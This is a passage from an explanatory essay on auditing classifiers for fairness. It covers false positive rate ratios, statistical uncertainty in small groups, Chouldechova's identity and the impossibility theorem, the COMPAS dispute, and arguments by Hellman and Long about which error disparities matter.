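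The method gives a variance, not a corrected ratio, so an auditor can't compare the result with the 0.8 threshold. The variance can also understate a serious problem in one group. If 39 groups have an FPR of 10% and one has 30%, the standard deviation across the groups is only about 3 percentage points.

### Too many small groups, or too few large ones

Combining characteristics multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations for a European audit covering three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Spreading a million honest people evenly across them would put about 386 in each, far fewer than the 1,400 needed above.

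Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns about this "multiple comparisons" problem. If an auditor tests 40 groups separately at the 5% level and no disparity exists, the tests will flag two groups on average, and the chance of flagging at least one is about 87%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Keeping the confidence intervals the same width then takes about 2.7 times as much data, which small groups are least likely to have.

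An auditor who avoids these problems by testing only large groups can miss a badly treated subgroup. For example, an audit of the fraud check by sex alone would miss the women in group B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. A population is half Black and half white, and half of each race are men. A classifier flags only the Black men and the white women, and it flags all of them. It therefore flags 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so it passes an audit by race and an audit by sex.

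One proposal is to compare the false positive rate (FPR) of every subgroup that a simple rule about protected attributes can define. It excludes arbitrary sets of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misjudges. Checking each subgroup in turn would take too long, so the auditor trains a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, which actual negatives the classifier flags. If that model does better than chance, its rule identifies a subgroup with an unusual FPR. No efficient method is guaranteed to find such a rule in every case, but ordinary machine learning often does.

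Kearns and colleagues used one program to train a classifier and another to search for the subgroup it treated worst. They applied this method to records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and treating 18 mostly racial statistics as protected. The resulting classifiers ranged from a 21% error rate with no measured unfairness to a 12% error rate with some. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given a 30% error rate. They trained and tested the classifiers on the same records, so the experiment shows that the search works but not that the fairness would carry over to new data.

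Their unfairness score multiplies a subgroup's FPR gap by the share of all records that are actual negatives in that subgroup. This prevents noise in tiny groups from dominating, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it sets a lower standard for minorities. With a limit of 0.01, a classifier could wrongly flag every honest member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass. The score also discourages collecting data. If a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall, the score is 0.007 when the group is 1% of the data and 0.14 when it is 20%. (The paper misprints the second figure as 0.014.)

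### Bootstrap intervals and minimum sizes

Lum and colleagues noted in 2022 that Fairlearn did not report uncertainty. The developers have since added bootstrapping to `MetricFrame`, according to the notes for Fairlearn's *v0.10.0*. The auditor chooses how many samples to draw and which quantiles to report.

Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns that bootstrap intervals are only as good as the original sample, and that overlapping intervals do not show that two groups are equal. Bootstrapping also fails on the 18-person example. Group b's only actual negative was not flagged, so every resample that includes this person gives the group an FPR of 0%. The bootstrap therefore shows no uncertainty in group b's rate, even though it is the least certain rate in the example.

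Fairlearn's ratio cannot exceed 1, so a bootstrap interval for it almost always lies below 1, even if the classifier is perfectly fair. Fixing which group's rate is the numerator avoids this, because the ratio can then fall on either side of 1. UCLA MII's *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation*, a guide to another toolkit, fixes the order in an example that compares racial groups with white people. The example draws 5,001 samples and leaves out groups with fewer than 150 people.

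A minimum group size removes the most extreme results, but 150 is a low minimum for comparing false positive rates. Two groups of 150 honest people, both with a true false positive rate of 10%, would still have a ratio below 0.8 about half the time. Minimum sizes also exclude the smallest minorities from the audit.

### Significance tests

Courts generally prefer significance tests to the four-fifths rule because the tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still have been 0.67, but men would have had the lower hiring rate.

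They consider the gap at the larger firm clearly more meaningful, and it is, but by a standard test, chance would still produce a gap this large there about 10% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.41 to 1.09 at the larger firm and 0.14 to 3.2 at the smaller one. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, it would be 0.57 to 0.78.

With enough data, tests also detect trivial gaps. Rates of 10% and 10.3% have a ratio of 0.97, but with 100,000 actual negatives in each group the difference is statistically significant. A significant result therefore shows only that a gap probably exists, and the auditor still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

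In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 people in each of the four counts (selected and not selected, inside and outside the group). For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rates. They tested the approach on selection rates in COMPAS and census data, using 20 random splits. For one small COMPAS group, a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. In the census data, their test detected a gap in a large group that the fixed threshold had missed.

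They also calculate when a group is too small to test. If a classifier turns down 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all turned down, before the test can show that it is worse off. They present their method as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, but its 5% significance level is also a convention.

### Prior assumptions and pooled estimates

The default prior that Ferrara and colleagues use treats every rate as equally likely, which suits selection rates near 50% better than low false positive rates. With this prior, if a classifier flags none of 10 honest people, the estimated false positive rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, which is far too high if the true rate is 1%. A better-informed prior would help.

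One such prior comes from pooling, which moves each group's estimated rate towards the overall rate, with the largest shifts for small groups. Suppose the overall FPR is 10% and the auditor gives it the weight of 20 people. A group with 4 wrong flags among 10 honest people then has an estimated FPR of (4 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 20%, instead of 40%. The lower estimate is sensible if the four flags were bad luck, but if the classifier really does flag 40% of honest people in the group, the estimate is only half the true rate.

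*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a subgroup's gap that sampling noise cannot explain, then averaging across subgroups. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20 would count as 4, and a gap of 25 points with an interval from −2 to 52 would count as 0. This stops a training program from responding to noise, but a group too small to test adds nothing to the measured unfairness, even if its true gap is large.

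### Requiring proof of parity

A significance test can miss a disparity when the sample is too small, so a test that finds none does not show that the groups are treated equally. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that who has to provide evidence depends on the starting assumption. If the auditor assumes that a system complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the company benefits from having little data. If the auditor assumes that it does not comply, the company has a reason to provide more data.

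Huang and Hooker take the second approach, using equivalence testing, which drug regulators apply when a company must show that two medicines work alike. The possible outcomes of their audit are pass, fail and insufficient information. They illustrate it with prices from 34 Illinois car insurers, and all 34 insurers failed one of the two tests. Drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk.

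An auditor could apply the same idea to false positive rates by passing a classifier only if the whole 90% interval for the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, and failing it only if the whole interval is outside that range. The fraud check fails because its interval runs from 0.39 to 0.52. The version with 47 honest people has an interval from 0.21 to 0.98, so there is not enough information to pass or fail it.

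This protects people better than a test that small samples pass by default, but it requires a lot of data. Two groups with the same true FPR of 10% have practically no chance of passing with 200 actual negatives each. They need about 3,100 each for an 80% chance, or about 34,000 if the FPR is 1%. To find that many people it knows to be honest, the agency may have to investigate thousands at random, which also burdens them.

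Himmelreich and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and requiring the model to perform well enough for each one. For false positives, the agency might have to show that the upper end of every group's interval is below, say, 15%. A group with 20 wrong flags among 200 honest people would pass, with an upper end of 13.5%. This rule needs far less data than a comparison, but if the groups were large enough, it would also pass a classifier with rates of 2% and 12%, which makes honest people in one group six times as likely to be flagged.

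For a group of 50 people, neither approach is likely to give an answer from one year's data. The agency can combine several years of data if the classifier has not changed, or read the files of the people the classifier wrongly flagged to see whether they have anything in common.

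## Why different base rates push false positive rates apart

Even when an auditor has enough data to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between two false positive rates, the classifier may not be treating the groups differently. In the invented fraud check, the FPR ratio is 0.449 and its whole confidence interval lies well below parity. Yet a score of 40% means the same thing in both groups, and the agency applies one cut-off to everyone. Most of the gap comes from the base rates, because 22% of group A are cheating, compared with 37% of group B.

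### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that connects a group's false positive rate to its base rate. The equation follows from the definitions of the rates alone.

The PPV is the share of flagged people who are actual positives, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of correct flags is the number of actual positives multiplied by the TPR. Putting these together:

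Wrong flags = actual positives × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by the number of actual negatives turns the left side into the FPR. On the right, it leaves actual positives divided by actual negatives. These are the odds that a member of the group is a positive, or p/(1 − p) if p is the base rate. The result is:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The equation reproduces both false positive rates in the fraud check.

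| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds | 220/780 = 0.282 | 370/630 = 0.587 | 2.08 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag | 150/150 = 1 | 270/330 = 0.818 | 0.82 |
| TPR | 150/220 = 0.682 | 330/370 = 0.892 | 1.31 |
| FPR (the three multiplied) | 0.192 | 0.429 | 2.23 |

The last column splits the max-to-min ratio of 2.23 into three factors. The difference in base-rate odds alone would make group B's false positive rate 2.08 times group A's. Flags are slightly more reliable in group B, which lowers the ratio, but the classifier also catches a larger share of group B's cheats, which raises the ratio by slightly more.

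The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every classifier, including a discriminatory one. A company therefore cannot defend its system by showing that its error rates satisfy the identity.

Suppose a classifier has the same PPV and the same TPR in both groups. Two of the three factors then cancel, and the ratio of the two FPRs equals the ratio of the base-rate odds. With base rates of 20% and 24%, the odds are 0.25 and 0.316, so the FPR ratio is 0.79. The classifier's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of cheats in each, but it fails a parity threshold of 0.8 because the base rates differ by four percentage points. When the thing being predicted is rare, the odds are almost the same as the base rate, and a gap between 2% and 2.5% is enough to fail.

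An auditor can still have equal false positive rates and equal PPVs if the TPRs differ. In the fraud check, the agency would have to catch 2.08 times as large a share of group A's cheats as of group B's, for example 83% against 40%. Equal false positive rates are therefore possible, but the PPVs or the TPRs must differ between the groups.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

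- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a given score, that share turn out to be actual positives.
- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

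The fraud check shows why. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of cheats, which is 220 in group A and 370 in group B. Let x be the average score of an honest person and y the average score of a cheat. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups, so:

780x + 220y = 220

630x + 370y = 370

Rearranging gives x = 0.282(1 − y) for group A and x = 0.587(1 − y) for group B. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every cheat scores 100% and every honest person scores 0%. The real averages for honest people are 16.9% in group A and 27.1% in group B, and those for cheats are 40.0% and 53.8%.

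If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions. One solution, giving everybody the same score, is always available but is useless for choosing whom to investigate. Whether a more informative score can meet all three conditions depends on the data.

Real audits allow some tolerance, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. In that version, if the three conditions nearly hold, then the score is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. If each condition holds to within 1%, a formula in the proof guarantees that the base rates differ by at most 10.5 percentage points or that actual positives have an average score of at least 89.5%. At a tolerance of 5%, the figures are about 32 points and 68%. The base rates in the fraud check are 15 points apart, so the theorem requires actual positives to have an average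 score of at least 89.5% at the 1% tolerance but sets no minimum at 5%.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real data sets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting measures at once, and concludes that the theorems often overstate the trade-off in practice. Whether this helps an auditor depends on how "close" is measured. Suppose a classifier has a PPV and a TPR of 99% in both groups of the fraud check. The identity then gives false positive rates of 0.28% and 0.59%. Most people would call rates 0.3 points apart close, but their ratio is 0.48, hardly better than before. As accuracy improves, the difference shrinks towards zero, but the ratio stays equal to the ratio of the base-rate odds until no false positives are left.

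Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration in the scores and equal error rates only in the decisions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when this is possible, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). It can work because calibrated scores can still give groups different PPVs at a cut-off, as in the fraud check, where they were 50% and 55%. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* also considers people who respond to the rule, for instance by cheating less when the agency is more likely to catch them. It finds that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal PPVs, even for quite different groups. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier can do this only if the base rates end up equal, so the rule has to change how people behave as well as how the agency sorts them.

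Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) generalize the conflict in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They prove that when the groups' data differ, no finite checklist of group comparisons can certify that a model is fair, because some further comparison will always show a gap. This holds even when the base rates are equal. They also show that when base rates differ, removing all trace of the group from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything useful for prediction. Partial removal is possible, but the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a designer gives up for the same predictive power. An agency can still equalize one chosen measure at one cut-off, which is all that a target for the FPR ratio requires.

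### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, made these results famous. In 2016, ProPublica criticised its error rates. It found a false positive rate of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. It also found that 47.7% of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded that the scores had similar predictive values for both races. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that reoffending rates were also similar at individual scores. Among defendants who scored seven out of ten, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe called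 the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

ProPublica replied that this was true but not the whole story. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% did. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the journalists that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. (The reply also says that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, which divides by the wrong number. The 45% is a share of those who did not reoffend. Among those rated higher risk, the error was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones.)

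The comparison of 59% with 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a calibrated score with a single cut-off usually flags a share of each group that differs from the group's base rate. The invented agency flags 60% of group B, where 37% are cheating, because it chooses to investigate some people who are probably honest.

Chouldechova's identity breaks the disparity in error rates into its parts.

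| | Black defendants | White defendants | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 966/1,488 = 0.649 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 349/505 = 0.691 | 0.85 |
| TPR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

Northpointe was right that a gap had to appear somewhere, because with base rates of 51% and 39%, a score whose flags are equally reliable for both races cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both. Even with equal PPVs and TPRs, the higher false positive rate would have been 1.63 times the lower. To equalize false positive rates at its actual PPVs, COMPAS would have had to flag white reoffenders 1.39 times as often as Black ones, but it flagged Black reoffenders 1.38 times as often as white ones.

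ProPublica was right about what happened to the defendants. The identity explains the 45% false positive rate but does not reduce it, and it does not show that the courts had to use this score, this cut-off or any score. The identity also takes the base rates as given, although ProPublica could measure reoffending only by counting new arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the police often arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same offence, especially minor drug crimes. Some of the measured gap in base rates may therefore come from differences in policing.

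ProPublica's data also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the journalists assembled the records raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica relied on, because each is a share of people with the same outcome. It has a larger effect on the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on. If the error rates stay the same and the base rate falls to 36.2%, the identity puts the PPV for all defendants at about 52%, down from the 61% that ProPublica reported.

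In the same records, an audit that looked only at the ratio of false positive rates would miss that the score exaggerated women's risk. The false positive rate is 32.1% for women and 32.4% for men, a ratio of 0.99, according to the COMPAS example in the documentation for Aequitas. But among defendants rated "high" risk, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. The exaggeration raised women's false positive rate by about as much as their lower base rate (36%, compared with 47% for men) reduced it.

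### Equal base rates, unequal false positive rates

Groups with the same base rate can also have very different false positive rates. Suppose the agency obtains better information about group A, and of the 200 people who scored 40%, half now score 10% and half score 70%. The scores are still calibrated, the cut-off is still 40%, and the same 220 people are cheating. But the agency now flags 60 honest people instead of 150, so the false positive rate falls from 19.2% to 7.7%. If the agency scored one such group with the old information and another with the new, the FPR ratio would be 0.4, even though both would have a base rate of 22%.

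Economists call the reason infra-marginality. The margin is the point at which a decision changes, here a score of 40%. Only the agency's treatment of people close to that point shows its standard. A false positive rate counts every honest person past the cut-off, however far past, so it depends on how the group's risk is spread as well as on the standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk and applied one cut-off to both. The population with more people at the high-risk end had a higher false positive rate.

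The group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate, as it did for COMPAS, but not always. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes slightly too far in claiming that it must for any calibrated score with a single cut-off. A third group with 600 people scored at 10% and 400 scored at 70% would have a base rate of 34%, well above group A's original 22%. Yet its false positive rate would be 18.2%, slightly below group A's 19.2%, because the score separates its members more clearly.

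Predictive values have the same weakness. The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test", which compares how often decisions are correct in each group. A lower share of correct flags in one group counts as a sign that investigators flag that group on weaker evidence. With the better information about group A, 70% of its flags are correct, compared with 55% in group B. The test would therefore indicate bias against group B, although the agency uses the same 40% cut-off for everyone. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) illustrates the same mistake with lending.

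An agency partly controls how its scores are spread, so infra-marginality does not clear it of blame. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants have the same 20% average risk of reoffending, and the official detains anyone whose score is over 30%. The official uses past arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for both groups, but no white defendant is detained. The gap in false positive rates reflects real discrimination, which an auditor who checked only the calibration and the cut-off would miss.

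### Three ways to equalize the rates

The agency in the fraud check has several ways to bring its false positive rates closer together. Each row of the table starts from the original scores, and the agency flags everyone who scores 40% or above unless otherwise noted.

| | Honest people flagged, A | Honest people flagged, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Cheats caught (of 590) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 150 | 270 | 19.2% | 42.9% | 480 |
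| Flag group B less | 150 | 121 | 19.2% | 19.2% | 381 |
| Flag group A more | 334 | 270 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 500 |
| Equal rates, still 900 checks | 251 | 203 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 446 |
| Better data on group B | 150 | 135 | 19.2% | 21.4% | 465 |
| Better data on both groups | 60 | 135 | 7.7% | 21.4% | 455 |

To lower group B's false positive rate to group A's, the agency would keep flagging everyone in group B who scores 70%, but only 52 of the 300 who score 40% (about 17%), chosen at random. It would still flag everyone in group A who scores 40%, so it would treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. About 149 honest people in group B would avoid an investigation, but the agency would miss about 99 more cheats.

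The agency could instead raise group A's false positive rate to match group B's. It would then have to flag about 205 of the people in group A who score only 10%, of whom 184 are honest and about 20 are cheating. The same 270 honest people in group B would still face an investigation. The FPR ratio would rise from 0.449 to 1 only because the agency would investigate more honest people in group A. An auditor who saw only the ratio could not distinguish this from the previous method.

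Many agencies can run only a fixed number of checks. If the agency equalizes the false positive rates while keeping to 900 checks, it moves about 112 of them from people in group B with a 40% risk to people in group A with a 10% risk. It then catches 34 fewer cheats and wrongly flags 34 more honest people.

With better data, the agency can flag fewer honest people in group B without missing as many cheats. Suppose new information splits the 300 people in group B who each have a 40% chance of cheating into 150 at 10% and 150 at 70%. With one cut-off for everyone, group B's false positive rate falls to 21.4% and the ratio rises to 0.90. The agency flags 135 fewer honest people, nearly the same reduction as from flagging group B less, but misses only 15 more cheats instead of 99.

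Better data can also make the ratio worse. If the agency gets equally good information about both groups, group A's rate also falls, to 7.7%, and the ratio drops to 0.36, lower than at the start. Yet the agency would wrongly flag 195 people instead of 420, and an honest person's chance of being investigated would fall by half in group B and by 60% in group A. An agency that had to improve its ratio would have a reason to collect the new information only on group B.

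Sometimes the information missing from a score is group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men for this reason. Using race this way is legally harder in the United States, where courts presume that a government decision based explicitly on race is suspect. The same presumption applies to race-specific cut-offs.

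### What equal rates have cost in practice

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County records to measure how much less crime an agency prevents when it must keep false positive rates equal across groups. They first proved that the best rule for preventing crime under this requirement uses a separate cut-off for each group, and that without the requirement the best rule is one cut-off for everyone.

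They then used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants to build their own model, which predicted arrests for violent crime within two years and did not use race. They required every rule to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. Over 100 random splits, they trained the model on 70% of the records and tested each rule on the rest. With the same cut-off for both groups, the rule detained 32% of the Black defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime and 14% of the white ones, a white-to-Black ratio of 0.44.

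| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cut-off would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The mechanism is the same as in the fraud example with 900 checks. The rule detains some lower-risk white defendants and releases the same number of higher-risk Black ones. The paper calls the extra detainees "low risk" only because their scores were below the single cut-off, and some could have been just below it. The 7% is a relative increase in crimes that led to arrest, so any bias in arrests affects it too. It is also the increase from meeting the requirement exactly. A rule that only had to reach a ratio of 0.8 would need smaller changes to the cut-offs and would presumably lead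 to a smaller increase.

Later work suggests that the effect of separate cut-offs depends heavily on the size of the initial disparity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested `ThresholdOptimizer`, Fairlearn's tool for setting such cut-offs, in eight evaluations that included criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The study measured disparity mainly by the difference in selection rates, not false positive rates. The tool reduced the disparity for 9 of the 14 models that started with a difference above 20 percentage points, but increased it for 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points.

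Four models are too few to be sure, but the result makes sense. When two groups start out nearly equal, much of the remaining gap in the training data may be chance, and cut-offs that correct for it create a new gap when applied to other people. The five failures among the models with large disparities also seem to come partly from small samples or overfitting. Each succeeded when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the model.

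Narla also found that the tool gave different results on identical runs, because it makes some decisions at random, as the agency would with its 52 people in group B. Fixing the random seed made the runs match. In a live system, one of two people in the same group with the same score could still be investigated and the other not, purely by chance.

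## Which disparity to measure when base rates differ

Equalizing false positive rates usually involves a trade-off. In the invented fraud check, the agency could equalize them by missing more cheats or by investigating more honest people, and either way it would treat people with the same score differently. Whether that is worth doing depends on what, if anything, is wrong with unequal rates. Some scholars think a gap is unfair in itself, some treat it as a warning sign, and some think it doesn't measure fairness at all.

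### The burden on honest people

Group B makes up 45% of the honest claimants in the fraud check but 64% of those wrongly flagged. Honest people in both groups behaved the same way, so it seems they should face the same risk of investigation.

In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro turned this intuition into a requirement for machine learning called equalized odds. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the three devised randomized decision rules that give every group the same true and false positive rates. The three also studied a weaker requirement called equal opportunity. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equal false positive rates and Fairlearn as equal true positive rates, and both can be right, depending on which decision counts as positive. If granting a loan is positive, equal true positive rates give borrowers who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group, and if refusing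 one is positive, equal false positive rates do the same. In a fraud check, the positive decision is to flag someone, so equal opportunity for honest people means equal false positive rates.

Hardt and colleagues also argued that the requirement gives designers a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. In the fraud check, better data on group B would lower its false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a higher false positive rate does not show that the information about a group is worse. Their model of violent reoffending, built from the Broward County records, ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

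An agency can also meet the requirement by discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people into groups with the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the scores for Black defendants ranked people correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The fraud check works the same way. Suppose the agency stops using a fact that separates 200 people in group B who score 40% from 100 who score 10%. All 300 now score 30%, which is below the cut-off, and the scores are still calibrated. Group B's false positive rate falls from 42.9% to 23.8%, and the FPR ratio rises from 0.449 to 0.81, which passes a parity threshold of 0.8. Because it ignores a relevant fact, the agency investigates 120 fewer honest people and catches 80 fewer cheats.

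### The balance between two kinds of error

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a different comparison of error rates. She argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Predictive values help an official decide what to believe about a person, but in her view fairness is mostly about how officials act, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

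One of Hellman's examples is a baby who was in a house with a bat. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. Another is a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but wrongly convicting someone of a crime is a worse mistake than wrongly holding them liable for damages.

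The jurist William Blackstone expressed the criminal standard as a ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that required less proof against Black defendants than white ones would be discriminating. Hellman argues that balancing false positives against false negatives differently for each race is also discrimination. An auditor should therefore divide each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate and compare the results.

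Hellman's invented medical test shows how much these results can differ. In the example, 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues, take the test.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| PPV | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
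| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 6.5 | 0.14 |

A positive result is about equally reliable in both groups, but the mistakes mostly affect healthy Greens and sick Blues. In the fraud check, the last row would be 0.60 for group A and 3.96 for group B.

This comparison can give a different result from the FPR ratio. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in one group, and 20% and 40% in another. The balance (the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate) is 0.5 in both groups, so the classifier passes Hellman's test even though both error rates are twice as high in the second group. The FPR ratio between the groups is also 0.5, which reflects the disparity in false positives but not the one in false negatives.

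Hellman concedes that an unequal balance of errors does not prove that anyone applied a different standard. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release nearly all of them, and the balance would be nothing like Blackstone's. The balance depends on both the standard of proof and how strong the evidence is against the people in the pool.

In Hellman's view, the imbalance still gives an agency two reasons to investigate further. The data may be inaccurate in a way that hurts a group, and the greater the imbalance, the more it is worth spending to find out. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. If Black children had worse schools and left early, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a score that uses education turns past mistreatment into a reason for harsher treatment now, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

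Almost any classifier will show some imbalance when base rates differ, so the warning could apply to nearly all of them. Long objects to calling every gap in false positive rates "bias" for this reason. Hellman partly avoids the problem by limiting the concern to groups with a history of mistreatment, because there is already reason to doubt the data about them.

### Equal rates and unequal cut-offs

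The main objection to equalizing false positive rates is that, for a given score, it usually requires treating equally risky people differently. Long illustrates this with a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organizers know each person's stride length but not their height. Stride predicts height equally well for both sexes, and 80% of people with a stride of 160 are too tall. The organizers turn away everyone with a stride of 160 or more.

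Men are taller on average. In Long's example, among people who would have been safe, the rule excludes 40 of 80 men (50%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). To equalize these rates, the organizers would have to turn away a woman and admit a man who was just as likely to be too tall. Long doubts that the men have a grievance, since the rule ignores sex and stride is no worse a guide to height for men than for women.

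Long then supposes that officials use COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would receive the money more often than white defendants, so equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Some white defendants would then get cash that equally risky Black defendants were refused.

A supporter of error-rate parity could reply that auditors of a benefit should compare false negative rates, because the people with a complaint are those who needed the money and did not get it. However, COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones, so equal false negative rates would also mean favouring white defendants over equally risky Black ones. The supporter can accept this result, but then the principle no longer reliably helps the disadvantaged group, which was much of its appeal.

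Long's other main argument concerns a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But students who deserve an A have a 10% chance of wrongly getting a B in section 1 and a 40% chance in section 2.

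Filbert, who wrote an A paper in section 2 but got a B, complains that the grading was unfair to that section. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way there. Long argues that members of a group cannot complain that a procedure treats their group unfairly if being in it gives none of them a reason to prefer another group.

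That answer depends on why the rates differ. If the teacher mistook 10% of all A papers for B papers, the false positive rates would be equal in the two sections. In Long's example they differ, so either the A papers in section 2 looked more like B papers or the teacher marked that section more harshly. Long is right about Filbert if the papers were different. If the teacher was harsher, Filbert would have done better in section 1 and has a good complaint. The numbers of right and wrong grades are the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to look at the papers to tell which happened.

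An honest member of group B in the fraud check is in the position Long describes, because the agency applies the same cut-off to everyone and the scores are calibrated. In real cases, being in another group might also have changed the facts that go into the score. For example, a Black defendant could reasonably think that the police would have arrested them less often for the same conduct if they had been white.

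Long suspects that equal false positive rates seem fair because people confuse them with the equal chances of a lottery. Suppose the organizers knew that 50 men and 100 women were short enough to take the trip safely but had room for only 120 people. Each person should have the same 20% chance of exclusion (the paper misprints this as 25%). But the organizers can hold this lottery only if they already know who is safe, whereas a classifier is useful only when nobody knows that.

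### When different cut-offs are fair

Long does not insist on one cut-off for everyone. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a correct decision does no harm, flagging someone is worthwhile when their risk is at least:

harm of a wrong flag / (harm of a wrong flag + harm of a missed case)

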